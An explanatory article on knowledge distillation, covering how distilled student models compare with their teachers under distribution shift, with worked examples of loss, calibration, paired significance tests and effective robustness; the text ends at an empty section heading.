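# How distilled student models compare with their teachers on unfamiliar inputs: robustness, calibration and testing

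## What distillation is and what can change between teacher and student

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and so cheaper and faster to run. AI developers often use distillation to turn a large general model into a small one that does a single job, such as sorting customer messages or extracting facts from medical notes. A student can perform nearly as well as its teacher on test data that resembles its training data. Anyone who wants to replace the teacher with the student also needs to know how the student behaves when the inputs change, which such a test doesn't measure.

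### The distillation loss

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1. In distillation, the student also receives the teacher's full set of probabilities for the same input, known as soft labels.

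Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the method under the name "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that the probabilities a large model gives to wrong answers reveal a lot about how it generalises. For example, a model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times greater than the probability it gives to a carrot, and the label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information.

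The inputs on which the student learns to imitate the teacher make up the transfer set. They can be the teacher's own training data, or data that nobody has labelled, since the teacher supplies the targets. Where true labels exist, the usual loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) mixes the two sources. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, write it as

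L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, p_S) + λ · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Here y is the true label, and p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for the true label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all answers of p_T · ln(p_T / p_S), and is zero when p_S and p_T are equal. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's weight relative to the label's.

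A very confident teacher's soft labels hardly differ from the plain label. If the teacher gives one wrong answer a probability of one in a million and another one in a billion, the difference may be informative but has almost no effect on the loss. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided all the scores by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. Teacher and student use the same T during training, and the student goes back to T = 1 afterwards. The soft-label gradients shrink roughly as 1/T², so the KL term must be multiplied by T² to keep its weight.

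Suppose a parcel company sorts messages into refund, delivery and account. A customer writes that a vase arrived in pieces and asks for the money back, so the true label is refund. With invented scores, the numbers look like this:

| | Refund | Delivery | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's raw score | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability, T = 1 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| Teacher's probability, T = 2 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |
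| Student's raw score | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Student's probability, T = 1 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Student's probability, T = 2 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

The label term is −ln 0.787, or 0.240. The KL term at T = 2 is 0.095, and multiplying it by T² = 4 gives 0.380. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.310.

The teacher's soft labels change the direction in which the student's scores are corrected. The gradient for each score is proportional to the student's probability minus the target. Training on the true label lowers the scores for delivery and account equally, because the student gives each a probability of 0.212 and both targets are zero. Training on the soft labels lowers the account score, whose target is 0.057, but slightly raises the delivery score, whose target is 0.254. From this one message, the student learns that a complaint about a broken vase is closer to a delivery problem than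 to an account query.

Soft labels can transfer much of what a teacher has learned. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when also trained on the large network's soft labels. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation because the small network trained on the correct labels alone had no regularisation (safeguard against overfitting) of any kind, but the gap is large.

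### Probabilities, written answers and on-policy training

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the same loss applies at every position. Computing this loss requires access to the teacher's next-token probabilities and, in the standard form, a vocabulary shared by both models.

In one form of distillation, the teacher writes responses to a collection of prompts, and the student trains on them as it would on text written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes using this method to fine-tune existing Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with two or three passes over 800,000 samples. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so in principle little is lost. In practice, the student may see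 only one answer per prompt, which doesn't show how likely the teacher was to write something else. Thinking Machines also warns that a student trained on a teacher's outputs can pick up its style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

Both approaches have a weakness when they use fixed texts. During training, the student predicts each token from preceding text that it didn't write, usually the teacher's. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a worst-case result from imitation learning theory that if the learner errs at a small rate ε on the expert's path, its total error over n steps can grow as εn² instead of εn.

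In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a 4-billion-parameter student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, distilled a model of about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 to 800 million. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did on summarisation, and 1.7 times as much on translation.

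Agarwal and colleagues also varied the divergence. Forward KL, used in the loss above, trains the student to cover every output the teacher might produce. A student too small to do that can assign probability to text the teacher would hardly ever produce. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and trains the student to concentrate on outputs to which the teacher assigns high probability, but this makes the student's answers less varied.

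In on-policy training, the student trains on text it generates itself, but the prompts still come from a collection that the builder chose. A customer's message that resembles none of those prompts is as unfamiliar to the student as before. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes on-policy training as resolving the mismatch between training and use, which is fair for the student's own text but not for the prompts. Song and Zheng note that the teacher can also mislead the student when it has to continue from the student's mistake.

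### General compression and task-specific distillation

The word "distilled" describes models trained in two different ways. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, compressed BERT, a widely used language model of the time, before it was trained for any particular task. DistilBERT had 66 million parameters instead of 110 million and ran 60% faster. Users then fine-tuned it on their own task, as they would have done with BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, but it lost more on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. There it scored 59.9 against BERT's 69.3.

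In task-specific distillation, the student learns to imitate a teacher that already does the task. This can be combined with distillation during pretraining. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT for question answering, using a BERT already trained on that task as a second teacher. This raised DistilBERT's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 85.8 to 86.9, compared with 88.5 for BERT. *RobBERTje* (2022), a paper on a distilled Dutch model, describes TinyBERT as another model that combines the two stages.

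The possible causes of a student's failure depend on how it was trained. A DistilBERT fine-tuned on human labels had no teacher during that last stage, so any faults it learned from the task data did not come from imitation. A small classifier distilled from a large general assistant is smaller than its teacher, was trained on only one task, and learned from a model's outputs. Any of these differences might make it brittle, and comparing only the two models cannot show which one did.

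### Why a good match on the transfer set is not enough

The loss is computed only on inputs in the transfer set. On other inputs, the student's behaviour depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure.

A student can sometimes learn to recognise a class that is missing from its transfer set. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set in their digit experiment. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it still recognised most threes. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for "3", a constant that affects how readily it gives that answer, was far too low. Raising the bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on threes. But Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test set, which contained threes. A developer who didn't know that threes were missing would have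 had no reason to look for the problem and no data to fix it with.

Different students can also fit the same transfer set. If nearly all refund requests in the parcel company's transfer set came through a web form that puts an order number at the top, one student might learn to recognise what refund requests are about, while another might learn to look for the order number. Both would match the teacher and get the same test score. If the company then started adding order numbers to every message, the second student would send everything to refunds. The order number is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

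In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models did equally well on held-out data from the training source but differed on tests built to probe particular weaknesses, in medical imaging and language processing among other fields. The study was not about distillation. Soft labels constrain a student more than plain labels because they specify a whole set of probabilities for each input, but they do so only for the same training inputs.

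Students usually don't match their teachers perfectly, even on the transfer set. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. The students still disagreed with their teachers on many images. According to the paper, the transfer set may not contain enough information to tell a faithful student from an unfaithful one, or training may fail to find the faithful student even where the data would identify it. The paper describes this training failure as a key reason for the mismatch. More data of the right kind helps when the transfer set is inadequate, but it may do little to fix the training problem.

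### Three ways of being worse

A student can be less accurate than its teacher on shifted data, but some of that gap may already have existed on familiar data. The shift hurts the student more than the teacher only if the gap widens. Kannangara and Dutta report that it does. One of their students, with about 71 million parameters, scored 82.0% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, drawn from the same source as its training data. It scored 52.3% on HANS, which tests the same skill with examples where word overlap is misleading and where guessing gives 50%. Their teachers were not fully robust either.

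A student can also be worse calibrated than its teacher. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the messages it sorts with 90% confidence go to the right place. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the vase example, both models answer "refund", one with a probability of 0.876 and the other with 0.787, so they are equally accurate on that message but not equally confident. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, says more generally that training a student to match its teacher passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it ignores the message and gives each of three equally common categories a probability of one third.

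Third, the student may be less predictable, meaning that its test results and its teacher's record are a poorer guide to which inputs it will get wrong. Two students trained with the same recipe might both score 80% on shifted data yet fail on different messages, or retraining with a new seed might lower the score to 70%. Someone who has spent a year learning where the teacher goes wrong may find that little of that knowledge applies to the student.

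### Unfamiliar inputs and inputs outside the task

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, but it may still belong to the task and have a right answer. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In diversity shift, the inputs look different, as when a model trained on paintings has to recognise the same things in cartoons. In correlation shift, a misleading association changes, as when a model trained on digits whose colour goes with their label is tested on digits with the colours reversed. For the parcel company, a refund request written in teenage slang is an example of diversity shift, and the order numbers are an example of correlation shift.

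A message asking whether the company is hiring is an out-of-scope input for the sorter. None of the three categories is correct, so the sorter should decline to classify the message or hand it on. Softmax alone can't do this, because the three probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the message. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on requests covering 150 purposes, plus others that fitted none of them. The classifiers did well on the supported requests but struggled to identify the others.

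Researchers often use "out-of-distribution" both for unusual inputs that a model should handle and for out-of-scope inputs that it should decline, which causes confusion. A student that declined everything unusual would do well on a test of out-of-scope inputs, but it would also turn away a refund request written in slang, which it should handle.

The distinction also matters for the proposal to use many bounded AI services in place of a single general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is one source of this proposal. Distillation is a cheap way to make such services, and a tester can hope to cover a narrow task more fully than a general one. But people can still send a narrow service any input, even though its task limits its answers and training data. The service may therefore be easier to test, or its failures may just have moved to the unfamiliar and out-of-scope inputs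 that the test set leaves out.

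## Choosing the comparison and the test sets

A hypothetical bank uses a large general model to sort customers' messages into 20 classes, such as lost card, mortgage query and disputed payment. The model works from a prompt that describes the classes. The bank has distilled it into a small student and wants to know whether to switch. It tests both models on 1,000 ordinary messages, from the same app inbox as the training data, and on 1,000 shifted messages, written by customers of a smaller bank that it has just taken over. Every message belongs to one of the 20 classes. The student gets 94% of the ordinary messages right and the teacher 92%. On the shifted messages, the student gets 78% right and the teacher 88%.

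The bank would have switched on the first result alone. The 10-point gap in the second result matters directly to the decision because the bank is choosing between these two models. But that result doesn't show what caused the gap or how to close it.

### Four models instead of two

Comparing the student with the prompted teacher doesn't separate the effects of size, narrow training and distillation. Separating them requires two more models. One is the teacher fine-tuned on the bank's messages with correct labels. The other is a model of the student's size trained on the same messages and labels without a teacher. The accuracies below are from the same invented example.

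| Model | Size | Trained on routing alone | Learned from the teacher's outputs | Accuracy on shifted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher as prompted | Large | No | No | 88% |
| Teacher fine-tuned on labels | Large | Yes | No | 85% |
| Small model trained on labels | Small | Yes | No | 79% |
| Student | Small | Yes | Yes | 78% |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. Narrow training lowers the score by 3 points, small size by 6 and distillation by 1, which is well within the sampling error. A bank with these results should try a larger student before it tries a more sophisticated distillation method. If the small label-trained model had scored 84%, the teacher's outputs would have been the most likely cause of the student's lower score.

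The split depends somewhat on the order of the rows. The table measures the effect of narrow training only on the large model, and that training might hurt a small model more. Checking this would mean prompting the small model without training it, and many small models can't do the task from a prompt alone.

For the last two rows, the small models must match in everything except the source of their training targets. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes such a pair, with identical architectures and hyperparameters, one trained on the teacher's raw scores and the other on true labels. The main comparison in Kannangara and Dutta is among six ways of distilling, with no model trained on labels, so it can't show whether distillation made the students brittle or whether any small model trained on that data would have been brittle too.

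Size is harder to isolate, because large and small models often differ in their pretraining too. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers built on pretrained foundation models were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, and attributed this to the pretraining rather than the models' larger size. Choosing a small model from the teacher's family helps, though the two may still have been trained on different data.

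Comparisons of a small trained model with a large prompted one are common because they answer a practical question. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public datasets. The small models matched or beat the large ones at much lower cost. But the small models had trained on each dataset and the large ones had not, so the result has the same limitation as the bank's 94% against 92%. The paper also didn't include a shifted test.

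A developer who distils because there are no labels can't train the third model in the table, but can still run simpler controls. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model into a 0.6-billion-parameter student that summarises and tags news articles. The controls included the untrained small model, the same model with a few examples in its prompt, and the same model forced to use the right output format. On a quality checklist, the student's summaries beat the format control by 16.8 points but the few-example prompt by only 4.9. Students distilled from an equally large teacher that wasn't a reasoning model did no better than the untrained small model. The choice of teacher therefore mattered a good deal, at least on 93 test articles from familiar news feeds.

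The teacher shouldn't label the test set, even if it labelled the training set. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), a teacher labelled about 97,000 training prompts. It was the best of the candidate teachers, but its macro-F1 (a score averaged over categories, with a maximum of 1) was only 0.517. If it had also labelled the test set, it would have scored perfectly by construction, and the student would have been marked wrong each time it avoided one of the teacher's errors.

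### Building a test set for each kind of shift

The bank's takeover is a shift to a new source. Researchers often imitate this kind of shift by pairing two public datasets for the same task, and the result depends heavily on the pair. One of Kannangara and Dutta's students, trained to judge sentiment, lost 1.3 points when tested on Yelp reviews. Another student of the same design was trained to find answers in a text, and its F1 fell from 70.6 to 28.2 on questions from another source. Different labelling rules can cause part of such a drop, so the bank should have the same staff label both of its test sets.

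Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give exact definitions of diversity shift and correlation shift. Both concern features z that don't determine the label, such as the style of a picture. Write p for probabilities in the training data and q for those in the test data. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one of the two datasets

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features that occur in both

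Both measures lie between 0 and 1. If a fifth of the test messages are transcripts of phone calls, and the training data had none, the diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. For an extreme case of correlation shift, suppose there are two classes, card problems and everything else, and half the messages in each dataset include a card number. In training, 90% of the messages with a number and 10% of those without are card problems, and in the test data these figures are reversed. Each class probability then changes by 0.8, whether or not the message includes a number, so the correlation shift is 0.8.

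On real data, nobody knows the relevant features in advance. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to predict which dataset a labelled example came from, and apply the formulas to the features it learns. Most of the research datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift, and most training methods designed for robustness beat ordinary training on no more than one kind. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) found instead that a method that helps against one shift tends to help against others. Because these findings conflict, a good result on new sources is weak evidence of how a model handles reversed correlations, and the bank should test the two separately.

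To test for a reversed correlation, the bank has to guess which feature might mislead the student, tag its messages for that feature, and sample them so that the feature is no longer correlated with the label. Jeon and colleagues do this with images already tagged for several attributes, making every combination of attributes equally common in the test data. They can also combine shifts, and two together were usually harder than one, although a very hard shift tended to dominate an easy one. A set balanced this way doesn't resemble a real week's traffic, so accuracy on it is useful for finding weaknesses but not for forecasting.

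Class proportions can change while the messages within each class stay the same. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists this as a separate type of shift. After a card-skimming scam, for example, lost-card messages might rise from 8% to 30% of the total. If the student routes 70% of those correctly and 96% of the rest, its overall accuracy falls from 94% to 88%, even though no message has become harder. The bank can build this test by sampling its existing labelled messages in the new proportions. It should also give the takeover set the same class mix as the ordinary set, so that class proportions don't affect the difference in accuracy between them.

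Synthetic corruption is the easiest shift to produce in quantity. The bank could add typing errors or drop words at several strengths, and have someone check that the right class is still recognisable at each strength. ImageNet-C, the standard equivalent for images, adds effects such as blur and noise at five strengths. Jeon and colleagues note from earlier work that robustness to artificial changes doesn't guarantee robustness to natural ones, so corrupted text can only supplement real messages.

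To test how the models handle change over time, the bank should train on messages up to a certain date and test on later ones. A random split of the year's messages would put some from every week in both sets and hide the effect of the change. *Wild-Time* (2022) collects seven datasets that change naturally over time.

### Public benchmarks of natural shift

The best-known collection of natural shifts is *WILDS* (2020), whose ten datasets include medical images, satellite pictures and code completion. It selects shifts that caused large drops in accuracy and leaves out real shifts that didn't, so it is a poor guide to how often shift does harm. *WILDS* also notes that measuring a drop requires a suitable in-distribution test for comparison, and that the preferred test could not always be built.

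A newer benchmark comes closer to distilled language models. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, started with a million queries that people had sent to OpenAI models. They trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the English prompts and the OpenAI models' answers, then tested these students on prompts from later periods, other groups of users or other places. GPT-4o judged whether each student's answer was better than that of an "oracle", the same base model trained on data that included the test period, group or place.

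Across time, the shifted students lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Across user groups and places, they lost almost 90% and won 1% or 2%. The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy, so a model whose answers were always slightly worse would have a 100% loss. In the time tests, the oracle and the shifted student had the earlier months of training data in common, which may be why the gap across time is so much smaller. The results show that the choice of prompts in the transfer set matters, but not whether the shift affects students more than teachers, because the OpenAI teachers weren't included in the comparisons.

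### When the teacher has already seen the test

General models train on huge amounts of web text, which may include public test sets and their answers. A teacher that has memorised the answers will look more robust than it is, which will make its student look less robust by comparison.

Distillation can also pass a teacher's inflated test score on to its student. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained a teacher on the answers to GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, then distilled it into a tiny BERT model using a separate collection of medical exam questions. The student scored 74% on GPQA, compared with 26% for the same network without that teacher, which is about what guessing would give. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, repeated the idea with newer models and added a clean teacher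 as a control. A 0.6-billion-parameter student trained on the contaminated teacher's answers to general instructions scored 31.3% on GPQA, against 26.3% with the clean teacher. When the student saw only strings of numbers from its teacher, it scored 29.8% with the contaminated teacher and 28.3% with the clean one. The difference is three questions out of 198, so the evidence for leakage through numbers alone is weak. Searching the student's training data for copied test questions would have found nothing in either experiment.

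A teacher can also be familiar with a kind of input without having seen the test itself. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that web-scale image collections already contain the blur, noise and compression faults of ImageNet-C, so these corruptions may be familiar to a teacher but new to its student. The paper introduces six more unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and these separated modern models much more clearly than older tests did. For the bank's decision, familiarity with blurred pictures or misspelt messages is a real advantage because the teacher would keep it in use, whereas memorised test answers would not help with new messages. Testing on private messages that staff have labelled, written after the teacher's training data ends, rules out memorised answers without penalising the teacher for that familiarity.

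### Comparing the models message by message

With 1,000 shifted messages, some of the 10-point gap could be luck. If each model had sorted its own separate sample, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) = 0.033

or about ±3 points, so the true gap would probably lie between 7 and 13. But both models sorted the same messages, and a confusing message is likely to defeat both. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for before-and-after data of this sort. It uses only the messages that exactly one model gets right. Suppose the bank's results were these:

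| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 740 | 40 |
| Student wrong | 140 | 80 |

The test statistic is (140 − 40)² / (140 + 40), or 55.6. If the models were equally accurate, it would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20, so the gap is clearly real. The gap's margin of error shrinks to ±2.6 points.

Pairing makes more difference on the ordinary messages, where the student leads by 2 points. Treating the samples as independent gives a margin of ±2.2 points, so the lead could be chance. If the student alone was right on 40 messages and the teacher alone on 20, McNemar's statistic is 6.7 and the lead is probably real. If those counts were 70 and 50, the lead would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be 3.3, so the lead could be chance. The two models' accuracies can be the same in both cases, so the bank has to keep each model's result on every message.

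Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing more than doubles the apparent error for a typical compressed copy of a language model. Pairing helps less in the bank's example because the student and teacher disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy usually do.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good, since almost any gap could go undetected in a small enough sample. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance and then testing whether the true difference is smaller. Singh also recommends reporting the rate of disagreement beside the difference in accuracy. In 128 of 145 comparisons where a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, the two models answered different sets of questions correctly.

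For an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models are within a margin m of each other, Singh's formula gives a test set of about 6.18 × d / m² items, where d is the share of items on which exactly one model is right. With a 2-point margin, that is 928 messages if d is 6%, as in the first ordinary case, and 2,783 if d is 18%, as in the shifted set. To show that a retrained student has caught up with the teacher on the new customers' messages, the bank will need to label nearly 1,800 more of them.

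## Measuring how much accuracy falls under shift

The bank's student lost 16 points of accuracy between the ordinary and the shifted messages, and its teacher lost 4. Measuring robustness by the size of the drop penalizes models that do well on familiar data, because they have more accuracy to lose. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one classifier that scores 80% on a standard test and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second loses 14 points and the first only 5, yet the second is more accurate on both tests. Judging its 76% requires knowing what a model that scores 90% on the standard test normally scores under that shift.

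### Accuracy above or below the line

Taori and colleagues collected 204 models that classify ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They looked first at 78 models trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness. For these, accuracy on the standard test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newer test set built the same way. Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below that trend:

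effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Here β is the accuracy the trend predicts under shift. To find it, researchers convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), and fit a straight line to the results. The trend would have to bend without this conversion, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose the bank trains several classifiers only on its ordinary messages, tests them all on both sets, and gets a line with slope 1 and intercept −1.2. Because the slope is 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds of being right by the same factor, here e^−1.2, or 0.30. The student's odds on ordinary messages are 94 to 6, or 15.7 to 1. The line predicts odds of 4.7 to 1 on the shifted messages, which is an accuracy of 82.5%.

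| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary messages | 94% | 92% |
| Its logit | 2.75 | 2.44 |
| Predicted logit under shift | 1.55 | 1.24 |
| Predicted accuracy under shift | 82.5% | 77.6% |
| Actual accuracy under shift | 78% | 88% |
| Effective robustness | −4.5 points | +10.4 points |

Each score comes from 1,000 messages, so even if the line were exact, the margin of error would be about ±4.6 points for the student and ±4.5 for the teacher. The teacher clearly does better than the line predicts, but the student's shortfall could be due to chance.

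Fitting a line takes many models, though they can be ones that take little compute to train. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) varied the size, settings and training time of image classifiers, and trained some on random samples of 1% to 80% of the data. All these changes moved models along the line. The bank could therefore get most of its points by retraining one small classifier on different fractions of its messages.

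A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate under shift than an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test that uses neighbouring frames of a video. But the versions built on a standard network, ResNet-50, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network with ordinary training. Their effective robustness was positive only because their accuracy on normal images had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the difference in accuracy under shift between a model and its modified version, which they call relative robustness. A bank choosing between two models should look at that difference first and use effective robustness to help explain it.

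### When accuracy on familiar data predicts little

The line fits some shifts far better than others. Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line. R² was 0.996 for ImageNet models on the newer ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

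Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, showed hardly any trend. The task is to say whether each image shows a tumour. Models that scored 95% on the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. When the trend is this weak, the prediction is worthless, and so is any effective robustness calculated from it.

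According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the trend can reverse when models memorise noisy training data, so that those with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy under shift. A student trained on a teacher's answers also trains on the teacher's mistakes. The bank should therefore check that its students follow the same trend as the label-trained classifiers before it relies on the line.

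### What CLIP gained from breadth and lost by specialising

Much of the evidence that general models are more robust than specialised ones goes back to CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it to match 400 million internet pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a short phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon". This is called zero-shot use, because the model has not been trained on labelled examples from the task. The bank's prompted teacher works in much the same way.

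The table below compares CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet that has the same ImageNet accuracy. The ResNet-101 scores come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), and the CLIP scores come from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021).

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, fitted to ImageNet |
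|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, gathered the same way) | 64.3% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet Sketch (drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 32.6% | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 2.7% | 77.2% | 75.3% |

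The ImageNet-A row exaggerates the contrast, because its makers chose pictures that a model similar to ResNet-101 had misclassified. The other rows still show a large difference. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under seven natural shifts by up to 75%.

The last column shows the results after Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy over the five shifted sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. They say the gain in effective robustness almost entirely disappeared.

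That description is correct but easy to misread. The fitted model lost only 1.5 points under shift and stayed far ahead of ResNet-101. Most of its effective robustness disappeared because its ImageNet accuracy rose, which raised the score the line predicted for it. The same thing could happen at the bank. Fine-tuning the teacher lowers its accuracy on the shifted messages from 88% to 85%. If it also raises accuracy on ordinary messages from 92% to 96%, the line predicts 87.8% on the shifted messages, and effective robustness drops from +10.4 to −2.8. Effective robustness would then fall by about 13 points, although accuracy for the acquired bank's customers would fall by only 3.

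Specialising also reduced robustness. Radford and colleagues fitted classifiers to small numbers of labelled images, from one per category upwards. With 16 per category, the fitted model matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust, so higher ImageNet accuracy can't explain the difference. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP-type models of several designs and found that robustness fell but usually remained significant. It also tested models trained by CLIP's method on ImageNet pictures with their original captions. These showed no effective robustness, which suggests that CLIP's advantage comes from the breadth of its training data.

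### How fine-tuning can distort good features

One explanation for the loss is that training on a narrow set of inputs changes how a model represents those inputs but not how it represents others. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this happens in a simple linear model.

Suppose the score for "lost card" should be 2(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ counts the words that the bank's own customers use for a lost card and x₂ counts words that only the acquired bank's customers use for one. Pretraining has already produced the feature x₁ + x₂, so the classifier only has to learn to multiply it by 2. In the training messages, x₂ is always zero.

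Linear probing trains only the final multiplier and leaves the feature unchanged. It learns a multiplier of 2 from messages containing x₁, which is also correct for x₂. Full fine-tuning changes both the multiplier and the feature. If the multiplier starts at zero and training takes very small steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.6x₁ + x₂. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero in training and so produces no gradient. The score is still right for the bank's own customers, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, but each of the acquired customers' words adds 1.25 instead of 2.

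Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image datasets with shifts. Full fine-tuning had higher average in-distribution accuracy (85% versus 83%) but lower accuracy under shift (59% versus 66%). It changed the features more for familiar images than for shifted ones, as the theory predicts. This disadvantage under shift depended on having good pretrained features and a large shift. On a test set very close to the training data, full fine-tuning did better on both measures, and it could also do better under shift when the pretrained features were weaker.

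Kumar and colleagues did not study distillation, but their argument applies whether the training targets are human labels or a teacher's probabilities. In the example, x₂ is zero in every training message either way, so soft labels wouldn't prevent the distortion, but adding messages that contain x₂ to the transfer set would. Other remedies change the training procedure, for example by fitting the last layer first or averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

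Feature distortion can't fully explain CLIP's loss of effective robustness, because CLIP lost it even when Radford and colleagues left its features unchanged and trained only a classifier on top. A classifier fitted to ImageNet can come to rely on whichever features work best there, even if those features work less well on sketches. Radford and colleagues raised the possibility of such spurious correlations but said they could not confidently explain the loss.

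### Whether the reference test is fair

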